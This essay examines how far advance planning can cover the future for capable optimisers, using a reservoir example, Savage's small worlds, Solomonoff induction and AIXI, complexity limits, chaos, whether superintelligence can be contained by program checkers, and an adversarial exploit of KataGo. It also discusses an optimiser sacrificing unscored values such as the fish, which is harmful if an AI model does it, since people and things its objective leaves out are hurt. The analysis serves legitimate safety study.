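# Planning, Scenario Enumeration and the Control of Capable Optimisers: What Foresight Can and Cannot Cover

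## What does it mean to control something by planning ahead?

Planning means choosing actions ahead of time, based on a prediction of their effects. Decision theorists, economists, control engineers and computer scientists all study it, and all ask how much of the future a planner can settle beforehand. At one extreme, a planner tries to foresee every situation that matters and fix the right response to each, leaving nothing to decide once events begin. At the other, the planner commits to little and responds to whatever happens. Most real plans fall somewhere between the two. The choice of how much to settle beforehand matters more as the system under control grows more powerful, because a powerful system can do a lot of damage in a situation nobody prepared for.

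Take a reservoir with a town and some farms below it. Each month a program sets how much water to release, working from a table of expected inflows and demands. The program is the *planner*, though a person or a committee could do the same job. Its *actions* are the releases, and its *observations* are whatever it learns along the way, such as gauge readings. Its *model* is the description of the world from which it predicts results, here a single line of bookkeeping:

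$$s_{t+1} = s_t + w_t - r_t$$

Next month's stored water, $s_{t+1}$, equals this month's store $s_t$ plus the inflow $w_t$ minus the release $r_t$. The store is the *state*, which is everything about the present that the model uses to predict what comes next. A *scenario* is one possible future in as much detail as the model allows, which here is a sequence of inflows. The *objective* is the score the program uses to rank results. It might be the squared gap between demand and release, summed over the months, where lower is better. Squaring makes one severe shortage count more than several mild ones that add up to the same amount.

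The program is an *optimiser* if it searches many release schedules for those that score best. Engineers call its method *model-based control* because it chooses by predicting effects with an explicit model of what it controls. *Scenario enumeration* is the further aim of covering every relevant scenario in advance, with a list, a probability distribution or a set of models.

### Fixed plans and feedback

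A fixed plan is a list of water releases that the program carries out whatever the river does. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history of observations, so it can use feedback. For example, observations in March can change the releases in April.

Suppose the reservoir holds 40 units of water and the users want 50 units in each of two months. The only inflow comes at the start of the first month, and it is either 30 or 60 units with equal probability. The best fixed plan releases 40 units in the first month and up to 50 in the second. In the wet case, the users are 10 units short in the first month and have no shortfall in the second. In the dry case, they are 10 units short in the first month and 20 in the second, because only 30 units remain. The average score is 300. If the program instead reads the gauge first, releases half of the water it finds, and releases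 the rest a month later, the dry case has two shortfalls of 15 units, the wet case has none, and the average score drops to 225.

The policy is as much a product of planning ahead as the fixed plan, because someone worked out both before the rain fell, from the same list of two inflows. A policy written as a table needs a row for every input the program might receive. A rule like "release half" doesn't, because it also gives a usable answer for inflows that aren't on the list, such as 45.

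The reservoir's table is missing two things. The farmers plant according to the release schedule, so the demand column changes once the schedule is public. They are *unmodelled agents*, people who affect the outcome but appear in the model only as passive background. The objective also omits the fish in the river below the dam, which spawn only after a spring flood.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea of deciding everything at once its standard mathematical form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He called the object of a person's concern the world, and defined a state of the world as a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. This state is broader than the engineer's and can include both past and future, so it corresponds to a scenario. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is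 a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

His example is a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl. A sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it, and the cook must either use it or throw it away.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
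| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Savage considered two objections to this table and answered both by enlarging it. The first is that the cook may not know whether one bad egg ruins a six-egg omelette. The table then needs four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or bad and a bad egg may or may not ruin the omelette. The second is that one decision may lead to another, since a cook who spoils the omelette has to find some other breakfast. The list of acts should then include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Adding such acts turns a chain of decisions into a single choice of policy, made at the start.

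Savage attached the proverb "Look before you leap" to this view, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" to its rival. Taken to its extreme, the first proverb means choosing today, in full detail, one policy for the rest of your life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it, even for a picnic or a game of chess. He still kept the principle as his subject. On his account, crossing a bridge when you come to it means limiting your attention to a world small enough that you can look before you leap there. He had no general rule for choosing such worlds and doubted that a complete one exists.

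Later in the book, Savage explained that a small world is derived from the *grand world*, the full description, by ignoring some distinctions. In a carton of twelve eggs with one brown egg, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the one-egg world but a set of $2^{11}$, or 2,048, states of the twelve-egg world. Consequences are simplified too. In Savage's example, Jones buys a convertible, and what the car is worth to him depends on his holidays, his family's health and inflation. So a small-world consequence that seems definite is really a grand-world act with an uncertain result.

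This has an awkward side effect. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms of consistent choice and still yield the wrong probabilities. Let $h$ and $g$ be two small-world consequences, $h$ the better one, and let $P$ be the person's grand-world probability, with $E$ the expected value under it. The probability that the person's small-world choices reveal for an event $B$ is

$$Q(B) = \frac{E(h-g \mid B)\,P(B)}{E(h-g)}$$

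and this equals $P(B)$ only if the advantage of $h$ over $g$ is on average the same whether or not $B$ happens. Suppose dry and wet autumns are equally likely, and an extra unit of water is worth 3 in a dry autumn and 1 in a wet one. A reservoir manager who bets for prizes of water will act as though a dry autumn had probability 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or three quarters. The manager bets correctly, but anyone who copied the three quarters into a flood forecast would be wrong. Savage thought the danger remote. He also conceded that he knew no way to check for it without taking the grand world "much too seriously".

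### Can every problem become a small world?

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that Savage's successors forgot the restriction. His *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) bases this argument on where probabilities come from. A planner, Alice, begins with gut feelings. For each possible course of events, she asks what she would believe after living through it. These imagined beliefs usually conflict, so she adjusts them until they are coherent. She constructs her prior distribution last, by combining the adjusted beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then only recovers beliefs she has already settled on.

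The procedure works only if Alice can examine every situation she might face in advance, which is how Binmore defines a small world. In a large world, she cannot say which states will later seem reasonable, and she has to revise her state space as she goes along. Binmore remarks that nobody would argue Newton should have explored the possibility of a photon being in two places at once, and he denies that more computing power would solve the problem. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, illustrate the distinction with two products. Solid geometry can determine which can holds 12 ounces of soup with the least tin, but a flight control system's operating conditions are too complex and uncertain to support a similar claim that its design is optimal.

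Binmore's reading goes somewhat beyond the passage it interprets. Savage objects there to the size of the task, which a vastly stronger reasoner might still manage. Elsewhere in the book, Savage comes closer to Binmore's view when he remarks that the largest world, the entire history of the universe, is vague, and that removing the vagueness may ruin its universality. Binmore still sees a use for small worlds, and he has no objection to Bayesian methods in game theory or to statisticians' priors that have worked well in similar problems. Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, defends his father's small models as a place to begin, arguing that a big model that works has to start from a little one that works.

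Economic theorists usually reply that any problem becomes a small world once it is described in enough detail. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) dispute this reply in *Rationality of Belief* but state it well. The theorist starts from a "Grand State Space" in which each state resolves all uncertainty, including uncertainty about causes and about how information arrives. If someone raises a doubt that the states do not cover, the theorist adds it to their description. In the 1960s, the game theorist John Harsanyi showed that a player who does not know an opponent's aims or beliefs can treat them like a hidden card dealt at the start. Even learning general rules from experience becomes routine, because each state already specifies every observation that anyone could gather.

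The reply is hard to fault mathematically. The states can even be generated mechanically, by defining a state as any assignment of a consequence to every action. *A Note on States and Acts* gives a case with two actions and two consequences, which make four states. With $m$ actions and $n$ consequences there are $n^m$ states, and no pattern of results is missing. But the set is complete only relative to the lists of actions and consequences. If the reservoir program's consequences are "farms supplied" and "farms short", this method produces every pattern of supply but no state in which the fish die.

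Gilboa and colleagues accept the Grand State Space as a way to think about uncertainty, but see no rational way to put probabilities on it. The description of the states already includes any evidence that might guide the choice of a prior, so the prior must express beliefs from before that evidence, and there is nothing to base it on. Savage's axioms don't help someone who has no prior yet to form one, though a theorist can answer that they apply to a state space of any size, so a rational person will act as if holding some prior. Gilboa and colleagues' position seems fair to me for problems like the reservoir, where decades of river records can support a prior over inflows but no comparable record exists for everything that could happen to the valley.

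### What classical planners assume

Researchers in artificial intelligence met the same difficulty when they wrote programs that plan. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) lists three assumptions behind the "classical" planners, a family that goes back to the STRIPS program of 1971. The planner has full knowledge of the conditions in which it will carry out the plan, every action has a fully predictable outcome, and only the planner's own actions change the world. In the paper's example of the third assumption, nobody else will use the car and empty its tank. A fixed list of steps is enough under these assumptions because nothing can disrupt it.

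Their own program, Cassandra, drops the first two and builds plans that branch. If the goal is a coin with heads up and the first step is to toss it, the plan includes "turn the coin over" in the tails branch and excludes it from the heads branch, where it would undo the success. The plan also includes steps to find out which branch applies. But Cassandra must be given every source of uncertainty, and every possible outcome of each, before it starts.

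Cassandra keeps the third assumption almost intact. Its plans can represent outside interference only as uncertainty about the initial conditions. This works for rain, since a planner can treat "this is a wet year" as a fact that was true from the start, but it works badly for the farmers, because what they plant depends on a schedule that the planner has yet to choose.

### Five ways for coverage to fail

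Scenario enumeration can go wrong in at least five ways, and they need different remedies.

There may be too many scenarios to check. If the reservoir program distinguishes only three levels of monthly inflow, one year has $3^{12}$, or 531,441, inflow sequences. The model describes every one of them, but checking them all is laborious. Faster computers, coarser models and shorter horizons all help.

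A scenario may also be absent because nobody thought of it, such as a landslide upstream. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collected the names that different fields use for this and similar ideas, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy. Searching the model for longer will not find the landslide. The planner needs slack for surprises, or some way to reason about its own unawareness.

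The true world can lie outside the planner's hypotheses even when everyone can imagine it. Hydrologists may know that a climate can shift and still fit a model with a constant average inflow because it is simpler. Savage allowed for exclusions of this sort, in which a person drops some states as virtually impossible, and distinguished them from the merging of states that produces a small world. Bayesians cite theorems showing that evidence eventually leads to the truth, but Binmore notes that these require a prior that gives every state positive probability. A state that starts at zero stays there, however much inflow data the planner collects. The planner therefore needs a wider set of hypotheses, or a test that can reject all the current ones together.

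Some scenarios depend on the plan itself. For example, a dam's scheduling program forecasts water demand from last year's figures and sets a generous summer schedule. The farmers see the schedule and plant crops that need more water, and the forecast fails because the program acted on it. A longer list of demand figures does not help unless it shows how demand varies with the schedule, so the planner has to work out the schedule and the farmers' response together. Derbyshire (2026), drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, describes an extreme form, in which a decision destroys the existing space of possibilities and makes a new one, as building the dam may have done.

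Finally, the planner may have left out a value. Even with a perfect model of how each schedule affects spawning, the program will pick a schedule that kills the fish if that schedule scores best, because the objective has no term for them. Someone has to specify that the fish matter or limit how hard the program optimises. Faster computers help with the first problem but can make this one worse, because a more thorough search may find the schedule that gives up the last of the spring flood for slightly more irrigation.

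## Could a planner with enough computing power cover every possible future?

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that can do any calculation with these data. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. It wouldn't need a list of scenarios for the reservoir, because it would know which one will happen. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, trace part of the common belief in the unbounded power of a superintelligent machine to this picture.

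Real planners have a gauge and some old records, not perfect knowledge. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction for a planner in that position. It assumes only that some computer program could generate the world's behaviour, using coin flips for anything random. It is probably the strongest argument anyone has made that a planner could cover every future at once.

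### A prior over every program

Suppose the planner records each month as 1 if it is wet and 0 if it is dry, so that its observations form a string of bits. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could print such a string. Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits where the program should go. The chance of hitting on one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The probability of observing the string $x$ is the sum of these chances over all programs $p$ that print $x$ first, whatever they print afterwards:

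$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so the method favours simple explanations but excludes none. As data arrive, the planner discards the programs whose output doesn't match them and forecasts with the rest.

Now let $\mu$ be the true environment, the process that really generates the months. Its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The most important property of the method, according to Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, is that it dominates every such environment:

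$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This holds because $M$ is, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of all computable environments in which $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. None of the other terms is negative, so the total can't be smaller than $\mu$'s term.

This inequality limits how badly the planner can forecast. The simplest case is a world without chance, produced by a 100-bit program that starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$. Each time the planner predicts the wrong bit, programs that made the same wrong prediction held at least half of the remaining weight, and the planner discards them. After more than 100 mistakes, the total remaining weight would be less than $2^{-100}$. But the true program always keeps its weight of $2^{-100}$, so the planner can make at most 100 mistakes, however long it forecasts.

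For a world with chance in it, the right comparison is between the planner's probability of a wet month and the true probability. Take logarithms in the inequality and average over what $\mu$ produces. The expected information gap between $\mu$ and $M$ is then at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. That gap is a sum of monthly gaps, and the squared difference between the two probabilities in a month is never more than half of that month's gap. This gives Solomonoff's theorem of 1978, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states up to an additive constant:

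$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before month $t$. If the environment takes 100 bits to describe, the right-hand side is about 35. The sum on the left covers infinitely many months but cannot exceed this bound, so the error has to shrink towards zero. Each month in which the planner is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so on average there can be no more than 139 such months in total.

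This result doesn't require anyone to write down scenarios, because the class contains all hypotheses from the start, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones", as Hutter puts it. Some program describes a valley in which a landslide blocks the river in year 30, and that program gets some weight even if no hydrologist has thought of a landslide. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler saw no rational basis for assigning probabilities to a complete state space, but Solomonoff's theory at least proposes simplicity as one. The assumption that the world is computable is also less restrictive than it looks. Hutter showed that if some computable forecaster $\rho$ does well in a world that no program can generate, $M$ does as well as $\rho$, apart from a fixed penalty of $K(\rho)\ln 2$ in information.

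A real valley would take far more than 100 bits to describe, but a large $K(\mu)$ need not mean slow learning. Hutter's example is a forecaster shown the same photograph repeatedly. If the photograph takes a million bits to describe, the theorem allows errors on the order of a million. A sharper bound, which counts only the information still missing from past observations, allows only a handful of errors after the first look.

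The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a dam operator could still get a bad forecast in the month of a flood, and that single error can drown the town. Hutter could derive only weak bounds for individual forecasts. One odd consequence is that, after a long run of identical observations, $M$ gives a higher probability to a sudden break at a "simple" time, such as day $2^{20}$, than at an ordinary time close to it.

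### From forecasts to actions

Hutter extended the theory to a planner that acts, and named the result AIXI. Each possible environment is now a program $q$ that receives the planner's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI scores a policy $p$ by

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(p,q)$$

where the sum includes every program consistent with the history so far and $V(p,q)$ is the total future reward that $p$ would earn in $q$. It takes the first action of the best policy, observes what happens, and repeats the calculation.

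This covers some scenarios that depend on the plan. Farmers who plant more when they see a generous release schedule are part of some program $q$, so AIXI can learn their reaction from experience. The fish remain a problem, because AIXI maximises whatever its designer has chosen to reward. The class of computable environments also excludes AIXI itself, which matters once planners have to predict each other. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls AIXI the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. It explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average when environments are averaged using Solomonoff's weights, although another agent may earn more in a particular environment.

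### The price of covering everything

No computer can run either method exactly. To add up $M(x)$, a computer must find out which programs eventually print $x$, and some programs run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell the two kinds apart. A computer can still approach $M$ from below by running more programs for longer. AIXI is harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no procedure converges on its exact choices, though one does converge on choices within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

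A better forecasting method can't avoid this. For any forecaster that a computer can run, a slightly longer program can run that forecaster and always print whichever bit it gave the lower probability. The forecaster is then off by at least half on every bit, so its total error grows without limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) concludes that incomputability is a requirement for bounded error, not a defect of Solomonoff's particular formula.

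Hutter also designed a computable version that does at least as well, by his measure, as any agent limited to a program of $l$ bits and $t$ steps of computation per decision. It needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per decision, which is roughly $10^{30}$ times $t$ for programs of only 100 bits.

A forecaster that closely approximates the ideal one on average can still make far larger errors in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied a forecaster whose average loss exceeds that of the ideal one by at most $\eta$ bits. Its extra error is at most of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments with their prior weights, but it can reach the order of $\eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$ in a single environment. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K(\mu) = 100$ bits, this is about $10^{27}$, compared with a total error of 35 for the ideal forecaster.

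To produce this contrast, Li and Teng take an environment whose opening observations are very improbable under the ideal mixture. They replace the forecasts that follow this opening with coin flips and leave all others alone. The change hardly affects the average, because the opening almost never occurs, but it spoils one forecast after another in the chosen environment. Li and Teng think this may help explain why language models, which are trained to minimise an average loss of this kind, can score well on broad benchmarks and fail in rare settings. Their lower bound shows that such approximations exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them.

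### The choice of universal computer

A program's length depends on its language, so $K(\mu)$ depends on the choice of $U$. This matters little for forecasting, because any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length. A 200-bit interpreter, for example, raises the bound on total error by about 69.

AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of computer can make it stick to almost any policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the favoured policy is "release half". A punishing environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the planner releases half, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any other release. If this environment has ten elevenths of the weight and the ordinary mixture has the rest, the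 expected reward for a different release is at most one eleventh, or about 0.09. The expected reward for releasing half is whatever the ordinary mixture predicts, so the planner never tries anything else while that figure stays above 0.1.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because while the planner releases half, both parts of the prior predict the same observations and so keep their original weights. Every computable environment still has a positive probability, so this planner still counts as an AIXI. Leike and Hutter call such a prior "dogmatic" and proved that it can bring AIXI's average performance, measured with the ordinary weights, as close as you like to the worst possible.

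Planning differs from forecasting because a planner learns only what follows from the actions it takes, while a forecaster learns whether the month was wet regardless of what it predicted.

Requiring a natural computer doesn't yet exclude dogmatic priors, because nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Requiring that the computer can imitate a standard one with few extra bits doesn't help much either, since the dogmatic computer above needs only 4. If a rule fixes the standard computer first, the choice of standard becomes the arbitrary one. Gilboa and colleagues' worry about where the prior comes from therefore applies again, at least for planners that act.

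The usual fix is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation, whichever universal computer its designer picks. They doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by entering a trap it can't escape, where even the best policy can get little reward. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration works well where every mistake is reversible, but a dam operator can't safely let the dam overflow to learn what happens.

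### Counting policies

Suppose the planner uses one small, fully specified model instead of trying to cover all computable worlds. Hutter remarks that if the environment is known and deterministic, and the actions, observations and horizon are all finite, the planner can examine every possible behaviour in advance and pick the best. He adds that assuming a known environment makes the problem trivial. This is true only if it doesn't matter how long the search takes.

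A planner that chooses one of two actions, then receives one of two possible observations, and repeats this $T$ times has $2^{2^T-1}$ deterministic policies. Each policy has to fix one action at the start, one for each of the 2 possible first observations, one for each of the 4 possible sequences of two observations, and so on, which makes $2^T - 1$ decision points with two options at each.

| Horizon | Decision points | Policies |
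|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | $2^{31}$, about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | $2^{1023}$, about $9 \times 10^{307}$ |

A computer that checks a billion policies a second would take about two seconds to check every policy for horizon 5 and about $10^{299}$ seconds for horizon 10. The reservoir problem has even more policies. If each month has three possible inflow levels and the planner must choose one of three releases before knowing that month's inflow, one year has 531,441 inflow sequences but $3^{265{,}720}$ policies, a number with more than 126,000 digits.

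A planner doesn't need to list every policy. If the planner can see how much water is in the dam, and this month's inflow doesn't depend on last month's, the best release depends only on the month and that amount. The planner can solve December first, then use that solution to solve November, and work back to January. With 100 possible water levels, this takes 12 × 100 × 3 × 3, or 10,800, small calculations. This method, called *dynamic programming*, works because many different histories lead to the same state and need the same decision.

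It helps much less when the planner can't see the state. With a faulty gauge, two histories that end in the same reading may call for different releases, because one of them makes a high water level more likely. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under such partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite and no longer than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. The planner has to choose each action by considering what it would do after each observation that might follow, and so on down to the horizon. All known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved that they must.

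Planning is harder still with several controllers. Suppose two dams stand on the same river, each with an operator who sees only one gauge and can't talk to the other operator. A planner who works out both policies beforehand can't judge one operator's table without the whole of the other's, and at horizon 5 there are already $2^{62}$ pairs of tables. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even with only two controllers who share the same goal. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Because the problem is NEXP-complete, it is proven that no method can solve every instance in polynomial time.

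These theorems describe only how the computing needed for the hardest cases grows when a method must find the exact optimum for every problem in a family. A particular pair of dams may be easy, perhaps because one is so small that its releases hardly matter. Finding a policy within one per cent of the best may also take far less computing than finding the best, depending on the problem. Genewein and colleagues list complexity theory among the limits on any future superintelligence, and note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than the worst case requires. They admit that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a given feat is possible.

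### Chaos and the limits of measurement

Computing power doesn't help if the input to the computation is too coarse. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\delta$, it doubles every $d$ days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, then the forecast lasts for

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. Suppose the error doubles every two days, the forecast is useless at an error of 1 unit, and the instruments are accurate to a thousandth of a unit. The forecast is good for about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times better extend it to 40 days, and a thousand times better again to 60. A forecast for a whole year would need an accuracy of about $10^{-55}$ units. Each improvement in precision multiplies the effort and only adds to the horizon.

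Heninger and Johnson use chaos to answer Laplace. Exact laws and exact data might determine the future exactly, but approximate data don't determine a chaotic future even approximately. Instruments have finite precision, no model includes every outside influence, and chaos can amplify quantum uncertainty to a visible scale. Citing a 2012 book, they say weather simulations are useful for up to about ten days. That figure has probably changed since then, but the limit still depends on the logarithm of the measurement error.

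This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, which compares the planner's probabilities with the true probabilities given what the planner has observed. If the gauge readings leave even odds of a wet or dry spring next year, a perfect forecaster gives those odds and has zero error. Covering every future in this sense means assigning the right odds to each, which is much less than Laplace's intelligence could do. This is often enough. For example, a dam operator who knows how often droughts come can size the reserve without knowing the year of the next one. Heninger and Johnson warn that even the odds can be impossible to determine, since in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably.

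Readers of their post replied that a planner can act as well as predict. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long, but can keep the ball where the flippers can still control it. The sensitivity that makes long forecasts fail also lets small corrections have large effects. Suppose, for example, that the deviation from a target doubles at each step, so that $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the planner's correction, and that the planner can measure $x_t$ to within 0.001. Without correction, an initial deviation of 0.001 grows past 1 in ten steps. If the planner subtracts twice the measured deviation at every step, the deviation never exceeds 0.002.

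The dam is an example of steering. Nobody can forecast June's rain in January, but the town can know in January roughly how much water it will receive in June, because the operator stores the surplus and releases it later. A planner that steers follows a rule for responding to events instead of predicting them. This control lasts only while the planner keeps measuring and correcting, because the error starts doubling again once it stops. Other controllers can also work against the planner, and if they base their actions on randomness it can't observe, a small intervention made long beforehand will probably have no lasting effect. So steering extends control a long way, but only for a planner that stays involved and has enough leverage.

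### Can a checker rule out every harmful program?

One use of foresight is to inspect a machine before switching it on. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that no computer can do this reliably. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it strictly would then require simulating whatever it might run, which they consider impossible in theory and in practice.

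The argument rests on Turing's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will cause harm. Given any harmless program $A$, we could write a new program that first runs $A$ and then opens a dam's floodgates. The new program causes harm if and only if $A$ finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether $A$ finishes. Turing's theorem rules this out, so the checker can't exist.

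The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must answer correctly for every possible program. Many programs are easy to check. Anyone can read a program that compares a gauge reading with a threshold and prints "high" or "low", and see that it will not open the floodgates. A checker can also answer "don't know", and its users can refuse to run those programs. Linux does something similar with small programs that users want to run inside its core. It rejects a program unless a built-in verifier can establish that the program will finish and will touch only permitted memory. Programmers therefore write code that the verifier can check, for example by using loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds.

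This shifts the disagreement to whether a very capable system could be built that way. The verifier rejects many harmless programs, and its rules are much simpler than "cause no harm". A large neural network always finishes its calculation, so undecidability does not prevent checking a single output. It is still hard to specify which outputs are harmful, because the checker must also model the world they act on, and formal verifiers have their own limits there. If the system can write and run new programs, the original argument applies again unless those programs are also restricted. Undecidability therefore rules out an inspector that works for every program, but a builder could still accept only designs that an inspector can check.

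### Bounded rationality, chess and Go

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon drew a different lesson from the effort planning takes. In the 1950s he argued that economists should stop describing people as if they compared all possible actions. People have limited time, memory and knowledge, and he called choosing sensibly within those limits *bounded rationality*. His best-known proposal was *satisficing*, in which the planner sets a level that would be good enough, examines options one at a time, and stops at the first that reaches it. In the two-month reservoir example, a planner who wanted an average score of 250 or less would reject the best fixed plan, which scores 300, and stop at "release half", which scores 225. No option in this example is better, but the planner would stop without checking.

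Some economists replied that this is ordinary optimisation that takes into account the resources used in searching. But to find the best moment to stop searching, a planner has to know what further search is likely to turn up, which is often harder than solving the original problem. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the planner's computing ability and the structure of the task, and you can't understand how the scissors cut by studying only one blade.

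The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games of chess, which no computer will ever list. Strong human players look at perhaps a hundred continuations before a move. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and beat the strongest existing program in each. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as its opponent, Stockfish.

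AlphaZero avoids most of the enumeration by using a neural network to evaluate positions. For each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible move and estimates who will win. The program then searches the more promising moves and, where the search stops, uses the network's estimate instead of playing the game to the end. The search results are better than the network's initial estimates, so training the network on them improves the next search. Similar positions tend to have similar prospects, so what the network learns from past games carries over to positions that nobody has ever seen.

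This is strong evidence that good planning doesn't require listing all scenarios, or even a sizeable fraction of them. How far it applies beyond games depends on Simon's other blade, the structure of the environment. In chess and Go, the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, the result is indisputable, and nothing outside the game affects play. The players' goals are directly opposed, so a move that holds up against the best reply is safe against all the others. Losing a game also does no harm, and AlphaZero could play tens of millions of them.

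Some of these conditions matter less than others. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where players hide their cards, and DeepMind's MuZero reached AlphaZero's level without a copy of the rules for its look-ahead search. Both still had a definite score and unlimited harmless practice games, and those two conditions seem hardest to do without. Hutter observed that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because defining the driving problem is already a challenge.

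Even inside a closed game, judgement learned from samples can have gaps. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly by drawing KataGo into large circular formations that it misjudged, and a good amateur later learned to win the same way. KataGo had played millions of games, but hardly any with such formations. Once researchers knew about the weakness, they could at least add these positions to its training. The reservoir's operator can also practise on simulated floods, but each simulation contains only the kinds of flood its authors put in.

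## How should a planner treat possibilities it has not thought of?

One dam engineer judges that a landslide has a one in a million chance of blocking the river next year. Another has never thought about landslides. Neither builds anything to deal with one, so they can look alike from outside, but the first engineer can raise the estimate when a crack opens in the hillside. The second engineer, who has no estimate to raise, is in a state of *unawareness*.

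*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city rules forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the rules, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because the question never occurred to him. Such unawareness is awkward to study because asking him about the rules would end it.

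The word "unawareness" covers several conditions. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory overlooks the fact that a dog did nothing in the night, although he has every concept he needs to notice it. A checklist could have helped Gregory, but nobody can list an item they lack the concepts to think of.

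Being less sure of the probabilities doesn't help a planner with possibilities it has not thought of either. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, distinguish theories in which the probabilities are unknown from theories in which the list of states is incomplete. A planner might give an untested coin a 45 to 55 per cent chance of heads instead of exactly 50, but it would still be assuming that heads and tails are the only possible outcomes.

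### Why ordinary state spaces leave no room for unawareness

The obvious way to model an unaware planner is to start with a complete set of states $\Omega$ and mark the events she hasn't thought of. An event $E$ is a set of states. Let $K(E)$ be the set of states in which she knows that $E$ is true, $U(E)$ the set in which she is unaware of $E$, and $\neg$ the complement of a set. The table lists three conditions that Dekel and colleagues put on unawareness, followed by a standard assumption about knowledge.

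| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K\neg K(E)$ | If she is unaware of $E$, she doesn't know $E$ and doesn't know that she doesn't know it |
| KU introspection | $K(U(E)) = \varnothing$ | She never knows that she is unaware of $E$ in particular |
| AU introspection | $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$ | If she is unaware of $E$, she is unaware of being unaware of it |
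| Necessitation | $K(\Omega) = \Omega$ | She always knows what is true in every state |

She may still know that she is missing something, as long as she doesn't know what.

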